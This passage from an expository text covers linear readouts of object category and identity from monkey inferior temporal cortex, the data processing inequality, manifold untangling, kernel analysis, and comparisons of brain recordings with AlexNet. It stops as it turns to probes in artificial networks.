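Hung and colleagues also tested whether different sites carry different kinds of information. For each site and task, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gap between the site's average responses to two classes with the scatter around those averages. A site's ratio for category was correlated with its ratio for identity (0.54), but barely with its ratio for size (0.06) or position (0.17). The same randomly chosen sites served both categorisation and identification, and the information for both arrived at about the same time. The recordings therefore did not support some earlier researchers' suggestion that the two tasks depend on separate populations of neurons.

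### A few spikes are enough

Primates can recognise an object within about 200 milliseconds. Signals cross many synapses on the way to IT, so each neuron along the route has time to fire only a few spikes. A code that required counting spikes for hundreds of milliseconds would therefore be too slow.

Hung and colleagues tested this by shrinking the window to a single 12.5-millisecond bin, starting 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Trained and tested on that bin with 256 sites, the classifier chose the right category 70% of the time. The average site fired 0.18 spikes in the bin, or about 46 spikes across all the sites. Most sites fired no spikes and a few fired one, so the classifier's input was close to a list of which sites had fired.

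Using 128 sites, they also divided the usual window, from 100 to 300 milliseconds, into bins of different sizes. Bins between 12.5 and 50 milliseconds gave higher accuracy than a single spike count over the whole window, so the timing of the spikes carried some information that their total number did not. Bursts of spikes were more informative than isolated ones, and most bursts came at the start of the response. Hung and colleagues note in the memo that activity after about 150 milliseconds added progressively less to accuracy.

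Decoding an object from 12.5 milliseconds of activity requires choosing the right 12.5 milliseconds. The experimenters could do this because their computer recorded exactly when the picture appeared, but a brain has no such record. Hung and colleagues trained another classifier to detect from the same population's activity whether a picture was on the screen, and it did so accurately. This shows that the timing is available in IT, although they did not build a single decoder that both finds the onset and names the object.

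### Controls

As expected, the classifier's accuracy stayed close to chance when it used activity from the 200 milliseconds before each picture. A new picture appeared every 186 milliseconds, so this activity included responses to the previous picture. But the order was random, so those responses carried no useful information about the next one.

The category result needed a different control. With so many weights, a classifier can learn to sort 77 familiar pictures into almost any eight groups by treating each picture as a special case. It might then score well on "vehicle" even if the IT responses to vehicles had nothing in common. Hung and colleagues therefore assigned the pictures to eight random groups, matched to the real ones in number and size, and retrained the classifier using the same sites and pictures. Accuracy was significantly lower, so the real groups were easier to separate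 than the random ones. Machine-learning researchers later used arbitrary labels for a similar purpose, in what they called control tasks.

Two further analyses support the same conclusion. When Hung and colleagues held out 30% of the pictures instead of 30% of the showings, accuracy was only slightly lower. A clustering algorithm given the responses without any labels also produced groups similar to the ones the researchers had defined.

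These results don't show that IT neurons respond to category itself. The pictures differed in brightness and contrast, which the researchers had left unadjusted to keep the objects looking natural. According to the memo, simple measures such as average brightness or the share of dark pixels were enough to predict category to some extent. Members of a category also tend to share a shape. Tanaka (2017), in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision*, described recordings from 674 IT cells with 1,084 object images, in which objects of the same category again tended to evoke similar patterns. But his group had earlier found that single IT cells respond to moderately complex physical features. A study of 94 IT neurons states its conclusion in its title, *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*. A cautious reading of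 the 94% is that objects people group together also evoke similar responses in IT, probably largely because they look alike.

Hung and colleagues also tried a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. With more than 64 sites, it did no better than the linear classifier, so they concluded that the linear classifier was close to optimal. That may be true, but the more flexible classifier had few training examples from which to learn a useful curve. This result is better evidence that a linear classifier is sufficient for these 77 objects than that the responses contain no information that requires a curved boundary to extract.

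Finally, to test whether monkeys process pictures differently when they have to use them, the researchers compared responses at 104 sites during passive viewing and during a task in which the monkey saw one of two objects and, after a delay, picked the matching one. On average, a site's responses distinguished the two objects equally well in both conditions.

### What the authors did not claim

Hung and colleagues describe their accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the population. One reason is that a better classifier might extract more, while no classifier can extract information that isn't in its input. The other is that the pseudo-population treats the sites as independent. In the memo, they call the lack of simultaneous recording the study's "most glaring weakness" and suggest that correlations between neurons may contain additional information.

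But ignoring correlations can also make the estimate too high, as Meyers and Kreiman warned. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* found that decoders in two motion areas performed worse on the real recordings than on trials shuffled to remove the correlations. The typical effect was small, a 2.7% difference in the decoder's threshold. In prefrontal cortex, *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance* found very similar accuracy for neurons recorded together and for shuffled combinations of them. Neither result comes from IT, but together they suggest that the 2005 accuracies are roughly right and that "lower bound" is too strong a term for them.

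The last limit is that the experiment didn't test how the brain itself uses the information. A neuron in prefrontal cortex could in principle compute the classifier's weighted sum from about 100 IT inputs, and Hung and colleagues speculate that its synaptic weights might change with the task, but they didn't record from any such neuron. They write that their results don't imply that the brain uses only IT for recognition, or that it decodes IT activity the way their classifier does.

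## Information that is present and information that is explicit

The linear classifier that worked on recordings from IT in 2005 failed on a simulated population of V1 cells. Everything IT receives about a picture passes through the retina first, so IT can't have more information about the picture than the retina has. A classifier's success must therefore measure something other than the amount of information.

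### The data processing inequality

Let X be the object in a picture and Y the activity of the retina. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. With eight equally likely objects, the uncertainty is three bits before Y is known. If the retina's activity always narrows the choice to two equally likely objects, one bit remains, so I(X;Y) is two bits.

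When X can affect Z only by way of Y, written X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof adds up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. So I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term, which can't be negative, is the information about the object that is lost between the retina and IT.

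If a classifier's accuracy measured how much information an area carries about objects, classifiers would recognize objects best from activity in the retina, and no later visual area could do better.

The inequality applies to the whole retina and the whole of IT, so 200 sites in IT may well carry more information about objects than 200 cells in the retina, each of which responds to a tiny patch of the image. Learned knowledge is not an exception to the inequality, because a monkey's experience of faces affects how its brain transforms Y into Z but doesn't reveal which face is on the screen now. Memory could add information about the next picture only if the order were predictable, which is one more reason to randomise it.

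### Two units and a third

Processing can make a property easier to read without adding information. For example, take two neighbouring light sensors, each with the value 0 in the dark and 1 in the light. Class A is a uniform patch, which gives (0,0) or (1,1). Class B is an edge, which gives (0,1) or (1,0). If all four patterns are equally common, the two sensors together determine the class, so they carry one bit of information about it. Either sensor alone carries no information about the class, because it is lit for half of the uniform patches and half of the edges.

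No linear classifier can get all four right. Suppose w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive for both edges and negative for both uniform patches. The values for the two edges add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the values for the two uniform patches, so this total would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The best possible score is three out of four, which x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 achieves by getting only (1,1) wrong.

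Now add a third unit that multiplies the other two, x₃ = x₁·x₂:

| Pattern | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, both lit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, right side lit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, left side lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The sum in the last column is negative for every uniform patch and positive for every edge. Plotted on paper, the four patterns form the corners of a square, with each class at opposite corners. Adding the third unit as a third dimension moves one corner off the page, so a plane can then separate the classes.

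The third unit adds no new information, because x₃ can be computed from x₁ and x₂. It helps the classifier because multiplication is nonlinear. A third unit that computed a weighted sum of the first two would not help, since the classifier would still compute a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂.

Suppose that a later stage keeps only the value x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, which is 1 for an edge and 0 for a uniform patch. It is no longer possible to tell whether a uniform patch was dark or lit, and the stage has lost one of the original two bits about the pattern. But the accuracy of the best linear classifier has risen from 75% to 100%. IT may likewise carry less information about an image than the retina does, but in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

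DiCarlo and colleagues write that the ventral stream can't create information about objects, but it can reformat that information so that a weighted sum can extract it. They call information in that form explicit.

This definition should also require that the boundary work for new pictures. In a space with n dimensions, a flat boundary can divide n + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so a boundary in the space of their activity could almost certainly sort the 77 pictures of the 2005 experiment into any two groups. Separating a fixed set of pictures is therefore weak evidence that information is explicit. Information is explicit in a useful sense if weights learned from some pictures also work for others. How explicit it is depends on how many neurons and training examples the classifier needs.

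### Crumpled sheets of paper

In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) based their account of object recognition on this idea. They imagine a space with one axis for each retinal ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. One glimpse of Joe's face is one point in this space. If his face turns, moves or is lit differently, the point moves too. All the points his face could produce form a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. To recognise Joe, the brain has to separate his manifold from everyone else's.

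According to DiCarlo and Cox, the manifolds of two faces in the retina are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets don't pass through each other, so the retinal activity still determines which face is being seen. (An exception is an object that is mostly hidden or seen from an extreme angle. It can produce the same image as another object, and then only prior assumptions can settle which one it is.) But the sheets are so tangled that no flat boundary can separate them, and object recognition consists of untangling them.

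To illustrate this, they generated images of two model faces, 120 by 120 pixels each, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The manifolds were badly tangled in the pixels. They stayed tangled in the responses of 500 simulated V1 neurons, which filtered the images for edges at various orientations, but were separate in the responses of 500 simulated IT neurons.

The V1 simulation is better evidence than the IT simulation. The V1 units computed their responses from the images. DiCarlo and Cox tuned the IT units by hand, giving each a preference for one face and a broad tolerance for changes in pose, because nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images. Units built to prefer one face over the other will separate the two. So the IT simulation shows what an untangled population would look like, but only recordings can show whether the real IT resembles it.

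DiCarlo and Cox relied on the 2005 experiment, which compared about 200 IT sites with an equal number of simulated V1 cells. They concluded that the classifier succeeded only on IT because of the format of the IT responses, not because of the classifier's power. This seems right for samples of that size, but equal numbers put V1 at a disadvantage. A V1 neuron responds to a small part of the image, so a few hundred of them sample the picture thinly. The comparison shows what a classifier could do with a few hundred inputs, but not how well a linear classifier would perform with access to all of V1.

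Untangling is also different from invariance. If every IT neuron responded identically to Joe in every pose, his manifold would collapse into a single point, and a classifier could read his identity but not his pose. DiCarlo and Cox argue for a solution in which neurons merely keep their preferences, like the two invented neurons in the earlier example of a shifted face and car. This would flatten the manifolds and line them up, so that the pose stays readable too. On this view, the position sensitivity of real IT neurons is an advantage, although textbooks tend to treat it as an imperfection.

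Neither paper claims to settle how the brain does this, but both suggest that each area flattens its own inputs a little and passes on the result. Expansion may help. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that V1 has about 30 times as many output neurons as inputs, and the nonlinear responses of these output neurons spread the manifolds out, as x₃ did for the four patterns. Timing may also help. Two images that reach the eye within a fraction of a second of each other usually show the same object, so a circuit could learn from ordinary experience which images belong together, without anyone naming the object.

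A more specific proposal predates both papers. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (2023) describes a well-known model of the ventral stream that alternates between two kinds of unit. Some units respond to a combination of features, much like a logical AND, and make the population more selective. Others respond when any one of several inputs is active, like a logical OR, and make the population more tolerant. The product x₁·x₂ is an AND in this sense.

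### Recordings from V4 and IT

The next step was to replace the simulated early area with a real one. In *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase*, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) compared populations of neurons from the last two stages of the ventral stream.

They first checked how well each population distinguished one natural image from another, and found V4 and IT about equally good. So the advantage they later report for IT can't simply mean that the V4 recordings were noisier or less informative about pictures in general.

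Then they scrambled the images while preserving certain statistics of the originals. This had a much larger effect on IT than on V4, which suggests that IT neurons depend more on how features fit together. Finally, they changed the position, size and background of the objects. The objects were easier to tell apart from the responses of the IT population than from those of the V4 population, so the same information about identity was in a more usable form in IT.

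In their later review, DiCarlo and colleagues report that a linear decoder of IT responses generalised almost perfectly across these changes, with objects moving by 1.5 or 3 degrees of visual angle and growing or shrinking by up to a factor of three. That goes somewhat beyond the 2005 experiment, which changed size by at most a factor of two and did not vary the background.

Rust and DiCarlo traced the gain in tolerance to two properties of single neurons. IT neurons respond to larger parts of the image, so moving an object affects them less. Their ranking of objects, from strongest response to weakest, also changes less within that region. Li and colleagues had found that this second property matters most for a linear decoder.

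The pattern also appears in rats. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) describes linear classifiers trained on groups of 6 to 96 neurons from four visual areas. The researchers tested whether a boundary could separate two objects across all their transformations and, separately, whether a boundary learned from some transformations worked for others. Decoding was best in LL, the area farthest from V1. They also restricted the analysis to pairs of objects of similar brightness, which ruled out the simplest shortcut, telling objects apart by brightness, but left only three pairs.

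### Position, size and pose

If the ventral stream made only identity explicit, we might expect everything else to become harder to decode from early visual areas to IT. Position seems the clearest case, because neurons in early areas respond to small, fixed parts of the visual field, while neurons in IT respond to large ones.

In 2016, DiCarlo's laboratory tested this with a much harder set of 5,760 images, which showed 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, including animals, boats, chairs and planes. The experimenters chose each object's position, size and pose at random from a narrow, medium or wide range, and pasted the object onto a random photograph so that the background was unrelated to the category. They recorded from about 170 sites in IT and 130 in V4. They used linear classifiers to predict the category and linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a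 class, to estimate properties such as the object's position, size and pose.

Decoders recovered every measured property, including position, more accurately from IT than from V4. They did worse still with a model of V1 or with the raw pixels. So for these images, category and position both became more explicit along the visual pathway to IT.

In the retina, the position of a bright spot is easy to read because particular cells respond to particular places. The centre of a chair is harder to read when the chair stands in front of a cluttered photograph. Every part of the retina is then active, and a fixed weighted sum can't separate the chair's activity from the background's. To find the chair, the visual system has to do much of the same processing as it does to recognise one.

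With simpler pictures, the trend can reverse. Kamitani and Tong used striped patterns that filled the display, with nothing to separate from a background, and their orientation was decoded with more error from V4 than from V1. They measured blood flow in humans, so the comparison is loose. But the result fits, because orientation is already close to what single V1 neurons respond to, so later stages have little to add and may lose some of it. How explicit information is in an area therefore depends on the property being decoded and on how much else varies from picture to picture.

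Texture is another property that must be decoded from a population. V4 sites usually respond more to natural textures than to noise without that structure, but they also respond to contrast, so a faint texture and a strong patch of noise may produce similar responses at a single site. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) identifies the direction in which contrast shifts the response vector and removes that component from the data. A linear decoder could then reliably distinguish low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise. Texture and contrast could be separated because the sites differed widely in how selective they were for texture.

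### Thirty milliseconds

If untangling is a process, it should take time, and more time for difficult images. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*.

Kar and colleagues looked for images that primates recognize much better than AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that processes each picture in a single forward pass. They showed two monkeys and 88 people 1,320 pictures, 132 for each of ten objects such as a bear, a car and a chair. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two objects. To test the network, they trained linear decoders on its next-to-last layer. They measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and grows as two alternatives become easier to tell apart. The primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than the network's on 266 "challenge" images and within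 0.4 of it on 149 "control" images.

Next, they recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT while the animals did the task. They divided the response into 10-millisecond bins and trained a separate set of linear classifiers on each bin. For each image, they noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The classifiers reached that level for about 91% of the challenge images and 97% of the control images. The median time after the image appeared was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

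The challenge images did not take longer to reach IT. Neurons there began to respond to both kinds of image at almost the same time (the median difference was 0.17 milliseconds), and the timing in V4 didn't differ either. Around 150 milliseconds, the challenge images even evoked about 17% more firing, so the delay was in the linear solution rather than in the response as a whole. Monkeys also took about 12 milliseconds longer to choose on the challenge images, and people took about 25 milliseconds longer.

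During those 30 milliseconds, the information may already have been in IT in a tangled form, or it may have been in V4 or elsewhere and reached IT later. A linear decoder can't distinguish the two, because it fails in both cases. Success with a nonlinear decoder on the early IT activity would favour the first explanation, but failure could just mean that the decoder had too few examples to learn from.

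Kar and colleagues attribute the delay to recurrent processing, in which neurons exchange signals within an area or send them back to earlier areas. They report that feedforward networks predicted about half of the variation in the earliest IT responses but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds. Much deeper networks, and shallower ones with recurrent connections, predicted the late responses better. This suggests that recognizing the hard images takes more nonlinear steps, which a system can get by adding layers or reusing the same ones. The evidence for recurrence is indirect, because the experiment compared images and models but did not switch off any connections in the brain.

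### Explicit by accident

A property can be easy to decode even though no part of the system uses it. In the earlier example with three units, a linear classifier can learn any of the seven ways to divide the four patterns into two groups. One division separates edges from uniform patches, and another separates the dark patch from the other three patterns. The population makes all seven explicit only because it has enough dimensions for a plane to separate the four points in each of these ways.

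*Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category in human visual cortex* (2024) reports on spiking activity from the lateral occipital complex, a region of the human brain that responds to objects. The researchers used pictures in which shape and category varied separately, so they could tell which one the neurons followed. The neurons mostly followed shape, apart from some category-like responses to animals. Yet linear decoders could reliably classify the category, even in data that depended entirely on shape.

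A classifier can separate responses to animals from responses to other objects even if the neurons respond only to shape. This is easy when it is trained and tested on responses to the same pictures, since a population that distinguishes the shapes also distinguishes the pictures. The test pictures therefore need shapes that were not in the training set, because new pictures that resemble the old ones could still be classified by shape. If the boundary between animals and other objects still works for unfamiliar shapes, shape alone is a less likely explanation.

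Conversely, a linear classifier can miss a property that a slightly more capable decoder would find. With the two light sensors, a linear decoder can't separate edges from uniform patches, but a decoder that first multiplies the two sensors' outputs classifies every pattern correctly. The next area of the brain can do at least that much. So when a linear classifier fails on V4, the information may still be there, and the animal may need only one more stage of processing to use it.

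DiCarlo and Cox accept that the line between representation and reader is partly conventional. One could describe all of object recognition as a single, very complicated decision applied to the retina, and they call the difference "largely terminology". They prefer to draw the line at a weighted sum followed by a threshold because one neuron could plausibly compute that in a single step. Without some such limit, areas could not be ranked as their theory requires, because a reader with unlimited power and examples would always do at least as well on the whole retina as on the whole of IT. It could carry out the rest of the ventral stream's work itself.

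## One measurement for brains and models

A linear readout needs only a list of numbers and a label for each picture, so researchers can train one on a computer model of the visual system as easily as on recordings from a brain. Vision researchers trained readouts on a model within weeks of publishing the IT experiment, about a decade before machine-learning researchers began to talk about probes.

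### Recording from a model

*A Theory of Object Recognition* (Serre, Kouh and colleagues, December 2005) described a model of the ventral stream. Two of the paper's six authors, Kreiman and Poggio, had also worked on the IT experiment. The model extends the scheme mentioned earlier, in which units that act like a logical AND alternate with units that act like a logical OR.

The units in the first layer, S1, each respond to a bar at one orientation, like some cells in V1. A unit in the next layer, C1, takes the strongest response among several S1 units that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions and sizes. S2 units respond to combinations of C1 responses, which the model picks up from natural images without any labels. C2 units again take the strongest response, this time among S2 units that prefer the same combination in different places and at different sizes. In simplified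 form, the two operations are

S units: y = exp(−Σ (xⱼ − wⱼ)² / 2σ²)

C units: y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

An S unit returns 1 when its inputs x match its stored pattern w exactly, and less as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. A C unit returns the largest of its inputs, regardless of which one it is. Suppose three S2 units are tuned to the same curve on the left, in the middle and on the right, and return 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. If the curve moves from left to right, their responses may change to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, but the C2 unit returns 0.9 both times.

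Serre and colleagues showed the model the same 77 pictures and trained the same kind of classifier on randomly chosen units. They wanted to "record" from the model as one would from neurons, so they did not adjust it to fit the neural data. They trained the classifier on the standard version of each picture and tested it on the resized and shifted versions. With 100 C2 units, it chose the right category more than 70% of the time, about as often as a classifier trained on IT sites. With S1 units, its accuracy was barely above chance (12.5%).

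S2 units also did much worse than C2 units, although a C2 unit only passes on the largest of its S2 inputs. Taking the maximum can't add information about the object, so this is another case of processing that makes information more explicit. As with V1 and IT, though, comparing equal numbers of units favours the later stage, because each C2 unit draws on many S2 units.

The match with IT was imperfect. When an object moved or changed size, the responses of C2 units changed less than those of IT sites, probably in part because each C2 unit covers a very large part of the image.

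The model also let the researchers try tests that would have taken far longer with monkeys. They pasted the objects onto 98 background scenes, and accuracy fell steeply as the object shrank relative to the background, though it stayed above chance. When a picture contained two objects, the classifier named both categories correctly almost 40% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. *Latency, duration and codes for objects in inferior temporal cortex*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Kreiman, Hung and colleagues, presented the readouts from IT and from model units side by side.

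### When the model beat the neurons

In a 2007 follow-up, Serre and colleagues compared the model with people on a harder task. They used 1,200 photographs, half with an animal and half without, taken from four distances. People pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen an animal. Both the people and a classifier trained on the model did best when the animal's whole body was in view at close range, and did worse as the animal got smaller and the scene more cluttered. They also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures, with a correlation of about 0.70.

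In *Examining high level neural representations of cluttered scenes*, Meyers, Embark and colleagues (2010) showed the same 1,200 photographs to two monkeys and recorded the responses of IT neurons. They trained classifiers on the responses to half of the images and tested them on the other half. Accuracy again fell as clutter increased, but it was lower overall than with the model's units, and the classifiers' mistakes matched the model's less closely than people's mistakes had.

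Two other findings make the earlier agreement between people and model harder to interpret. Information about animals appeared in IT about 125 milliseconds after the picture, but in other studies monkeys began moving their eyes toward the target after only 100. The model's simple V1-like units also detected animals almost as well as its IT-like units. The model's upper layers therefore seem to add little on this task, so matching human performance is weak evidence that they resemble IT.

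The neural data had problems too. One of the monkeys was short-sighted in both eyes, and Meyers and colleagues wanted more experiments before drawing strong conclusions. Low accuracy might mean that IT represents animals poorly, that the recordings were too few or too noisy, or that the classifier needed more examples, and a single accuracy score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

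### Kernel analysis

Machine-learning researchers had a related problem with deep networks. They generally assumed that each layer improved on the one before, but had no agreed way to measure the improvement. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) proposed that a representation is good if it allows a model of the task to be both simple and accurate. They measured accuracy at every level of simplicity, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

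The method starts with the response vectors of n images and computes how similar each pair is:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

This function, called a Gaussian kernel, is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The similarities form an n × n table K. A standard calculation called eigendecomposition breaks K into n components u₁, …, uₙ. Each component assigns one number to every image, and its eigenvalue indicates how much of the similarity structure the component accounts for. The leading components describe the broadest differences between images, and later ones describe finer differences.

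The researcher then keeps only the first d components, fits a linear model that predicts the labels from them, and records the error e(d). Repeating this for each d gives the curve. With a good representation, the error falls quickly as d increases, because the differences that matter for the task are also the largest differences in the activity.

The two light sensors from the previous section show how this works. Choose σ so that two patterns that differ in one sensor have a similarity of 0.5. Patterns that differ in both then have a similarity of 0.25, and the four components are:

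| Component | Eigenvalue | Both dark | Right lit | Left lit | Both lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2.25 | + | + | + | + |
| u₂ | 0.75 | − | + | − | + |
| u₃ | 0.75 | − | − | + | + |
| u₄ | 0.25 | + | − | − | + |

The second component shows whether the right sensor is lit, and the third does the same for the left. Only the fourth separates edges (one sensor lit) from uniform patches. A least-squares fit to the first three components returns the same value for every pattern, so it can't detect edges, while a fit to all four detects them perfectly. If a later stage keeps only the value that is 1 for an edge and 0 for a uniform patch, the eigenvalues become 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the second component separates the two classes. Both stages contain this one bit, but extracting it takes four components at the first stage and only two at the later one.

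This differs slightly from asking whether information is explicit in the sense used so far. The kernel is nonlinear, so a flat boundary among the components can be a curved boundary among the original responses. Using a Gaussian kernel also means counting a task as simple when images with nearby response vectors usually belong to the same class.

The leading components stabilize with relatively few images, whereas held-out accuracy can depend strongly on the number of training examples. This is one advantage for neuroscience, because physiologists can show a monkey thousands of pictures but not millions.

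Montavon and colleagues applied the method to three types of network, using 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small photographs of objects such as cats and trucks. Later layers generally needed fewer components to reach the same accuracy. They then trained the networks instead to detect whether a picture was upside down, and measured how well the layers represented the digits and objects. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the first layers still made the digits and objects easier to classify. The same was true of a network that had first learned from unlabelled images. A plain network with neither feature showed no such improvement.

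The upside-down experiment used a separate model to look for information that the network had not been trained to output, as many later probing studies would. Montavon and colleagues also suggested applying the method to successive stages of a biological system. Yoshua Bengio was the journal's editor for the paper and later wrote the 2016 paper on probes with Alain.

### The same curve for V4, IT and AlexNet

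Two years later, *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2013) applied kernel analysis to recordings from monkeys. The researchers, who worked in DiCarlo's laboratory, wanted a benchmark that would work on any list of features, whether from a brain or a program.

Their pictures showed animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, with seven objects in each class, on randomly chosen backgrounds. In the low-variation set of 490 images, every object had a fixed position, size and pose. The medium-variation and high-variation sets, with 1,960 images each, varied all three by increasing amounts. In the high-variation set, objects could appear anywhere in the image, at very different sizes and in a wide range of poses.

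They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 and averaged the responses to each image over 28 to 51 presentations. They summarized each curve by the area under it, with accuracy (1 − e) on the vertical axis and the share of components used on the horizontal one:

| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
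| Model of V1 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best three-layer network | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Network trained mostly without labels | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| AlexNet | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

These scores are areas under a curve, not percentages of correct answers. The method fits and scores the linear model on the same images, so any representation that distinguishes all the images reaches zero error once the fit uses every component. Even if the features were unrelated to the classes, each component would explain an equal small share of the labels by chance, and the area would be about 0.5 with error measured relative to its starting value. The published scores seem to follow this scale, since the two weakest representations both score 0.52 on the hardest set. If so, the V1 model is barely above the 0.5 baseline on that set, V4 is a little further above it, and IT and AlexNet are far ahead of both.

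In the low-variation column, a three-layer network scored higher than IT, but it fell almost to the bottom on the harder sets, where the objects changed position and orientation. Without those sets, Cadieu and colleagues would have ranked the network above the monkey's visual cortex.

AlexNet, the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, nearly matched IT at medium variation and exceeded it at high variation. Cadieu and colleagues called it the first learning algorithm they had found that beat their estimate for IT. AlexNet had learned from about 15 million labelled photographs, while the monkeys had little or no experience with several of the object classes.

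### Missing neurons and noise

"Estimate" matters here because the comparison set 4,096 AlexNet units against 168 recording sites. To find out how IT might score with more sites, Cadieu and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller samples and fitted a curve to the results:

A(t) = a + b·exp(−c·tᵈ)

Here t is the number of sites, A is the area, a is the value A approaches as t grows, and d is a fitted constant. For IT, the limits were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.75 at the three levels of variation. Against these limits, AlexNet only ties with IT on the hardest set and falls behind by 0.06 on the medium one.

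Cadieu and colleagues thought their samples were already close to the limits, and the corrections for IT are small. But for V4 at high variation, extrapolation raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.66, a large enough correction to make that limit less certain. The electrodes also covered only a few patches of cortex, and we can't tell from a fitted curve what neurons elsewhere would have added.

The neurons' other handicap is noise, which AlexNet doesn't have. Suppose the differences between pictures give a site's responses a variance of 1, and the noise on each presentation has a variance of 4. The reliability of the measurement is the share of the total variance that reflects the picture. For a single presentation, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Averaging over 47 presentations divides the noise variance by 47, which raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 4/47), or about 92%. The remaining noise still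 leaves the neurons at a disadvantage.

In their 2014 paper, Cadieu and colleagues instead handicapped the networks by comparing equal numbers of units and recording sites and by adding noise to the networks' activations to match the noise in the recordings. They also scored the fitted models on images that weren't used for fitting. The best networks still rivalled IT. This is stronger evidence than the 2013 comparison, because neither the network's size nor its lack of noise can explain the result.

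Researchers also correct for noise when they use a network as an encoder to predict the responses of individual sites, because even a perfect prediction can't correlate perfectly with noisy data. If a site's reliability is 0.64, the highest expected correlation for any model is √0.64, or 0.8. A model with a correlation of 0.6 then has a corrected correlation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and explains 0.36/0.64, or 56%, of the explainable variance. If reliability is poorly measured and the estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

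Yamins, Hong and colleagues used this approach in 2014 with networks trained to recognize objects. They fitted weights that predicted each site's response from the activations in one layer. According to the summary in *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition*, the output layer predicted IT responses well, and the middle layers did the same for V4. Training the network only to recognize objects had apparently made its middle layers resemble V4.

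*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* fitted a linear map from a network's layers to predict responses at single electrodes, and tested it on images left out of the fitting. After correction for noise, the best layer for V4 reached a median correlation of 0.95, and a later layer reached 0.88 for IT.

### Equal scores and different computations

When two representations have the same kernel curve, a simple decoder can extract the categories from them equally well, at least for the images tested, but the representations may differ in almost every other way.

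One reason is that the kernel depends only on the distances between response vectors. Take the two neurons from the first section, whose spike counts were x₁ = s + c and x₂ = s − c, where s stood for brightness and c for category. Both neurons mix the two properties. Now build a second population with

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = √2·s

y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = √2·c

This population has one unit for brightness and another for category. A physiologist would describe the two populations very differently, and might report a "category cell" only in this one. But rotating and reflecting x gives y, which preserves all distances, so the two populations have identical kernel curves.

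Predicting each site's responses is a stricter test in one respect, because the network also has to account for differences between images of the same category. But this test can't distinguish x from y either. A linear map can undo the rotation, so both populations would predict a third one equally well.

An average over many images can also hide differences on particular ones. AlexNet matched or beat the IT estimate in 2013 but did far worse than primates on Kar and colleagues' challenge images. A kernel curve based on a single spike count per image cannot show the extra time that IT needs for those images.

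A good fit doesn't show how a system produces its responses either. In networks trained on visual tasks, earlier layers tend to resemble earlier visual areas and later layers later ones. Researchers often take this as evidence that the brain builds its representations in the same sequence. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* by training networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas through a single chain of layers, and another had a separate branch for each area. The branched network predicted the responses accurately without learning a hierarchy, so accurate prediction doesn't require one.

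*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that learned only from fMRI responses in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies, words or places. They predicted responses to new images about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks. Because many different networks can fit the same brain data, the researchers treated this accuracy only as a check that the networks were worth studying, and used other methods to find out what the areas respond to.

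## The first probes in artificial networks

Cadieu and colleagues trained readouts on a network's activations to compare the network with a monkey's brain. Around the same time, machine-learning researchers began training classifiers on the inner layers of networks without comparing them to a brain. Some worked on images and wanted to know what each layer contributes, while others worked on language and wanted to know how much of the grammar and meaning of a word or sentence remains after a program turns it into a list of numbers.

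### Accuracy layer by layer

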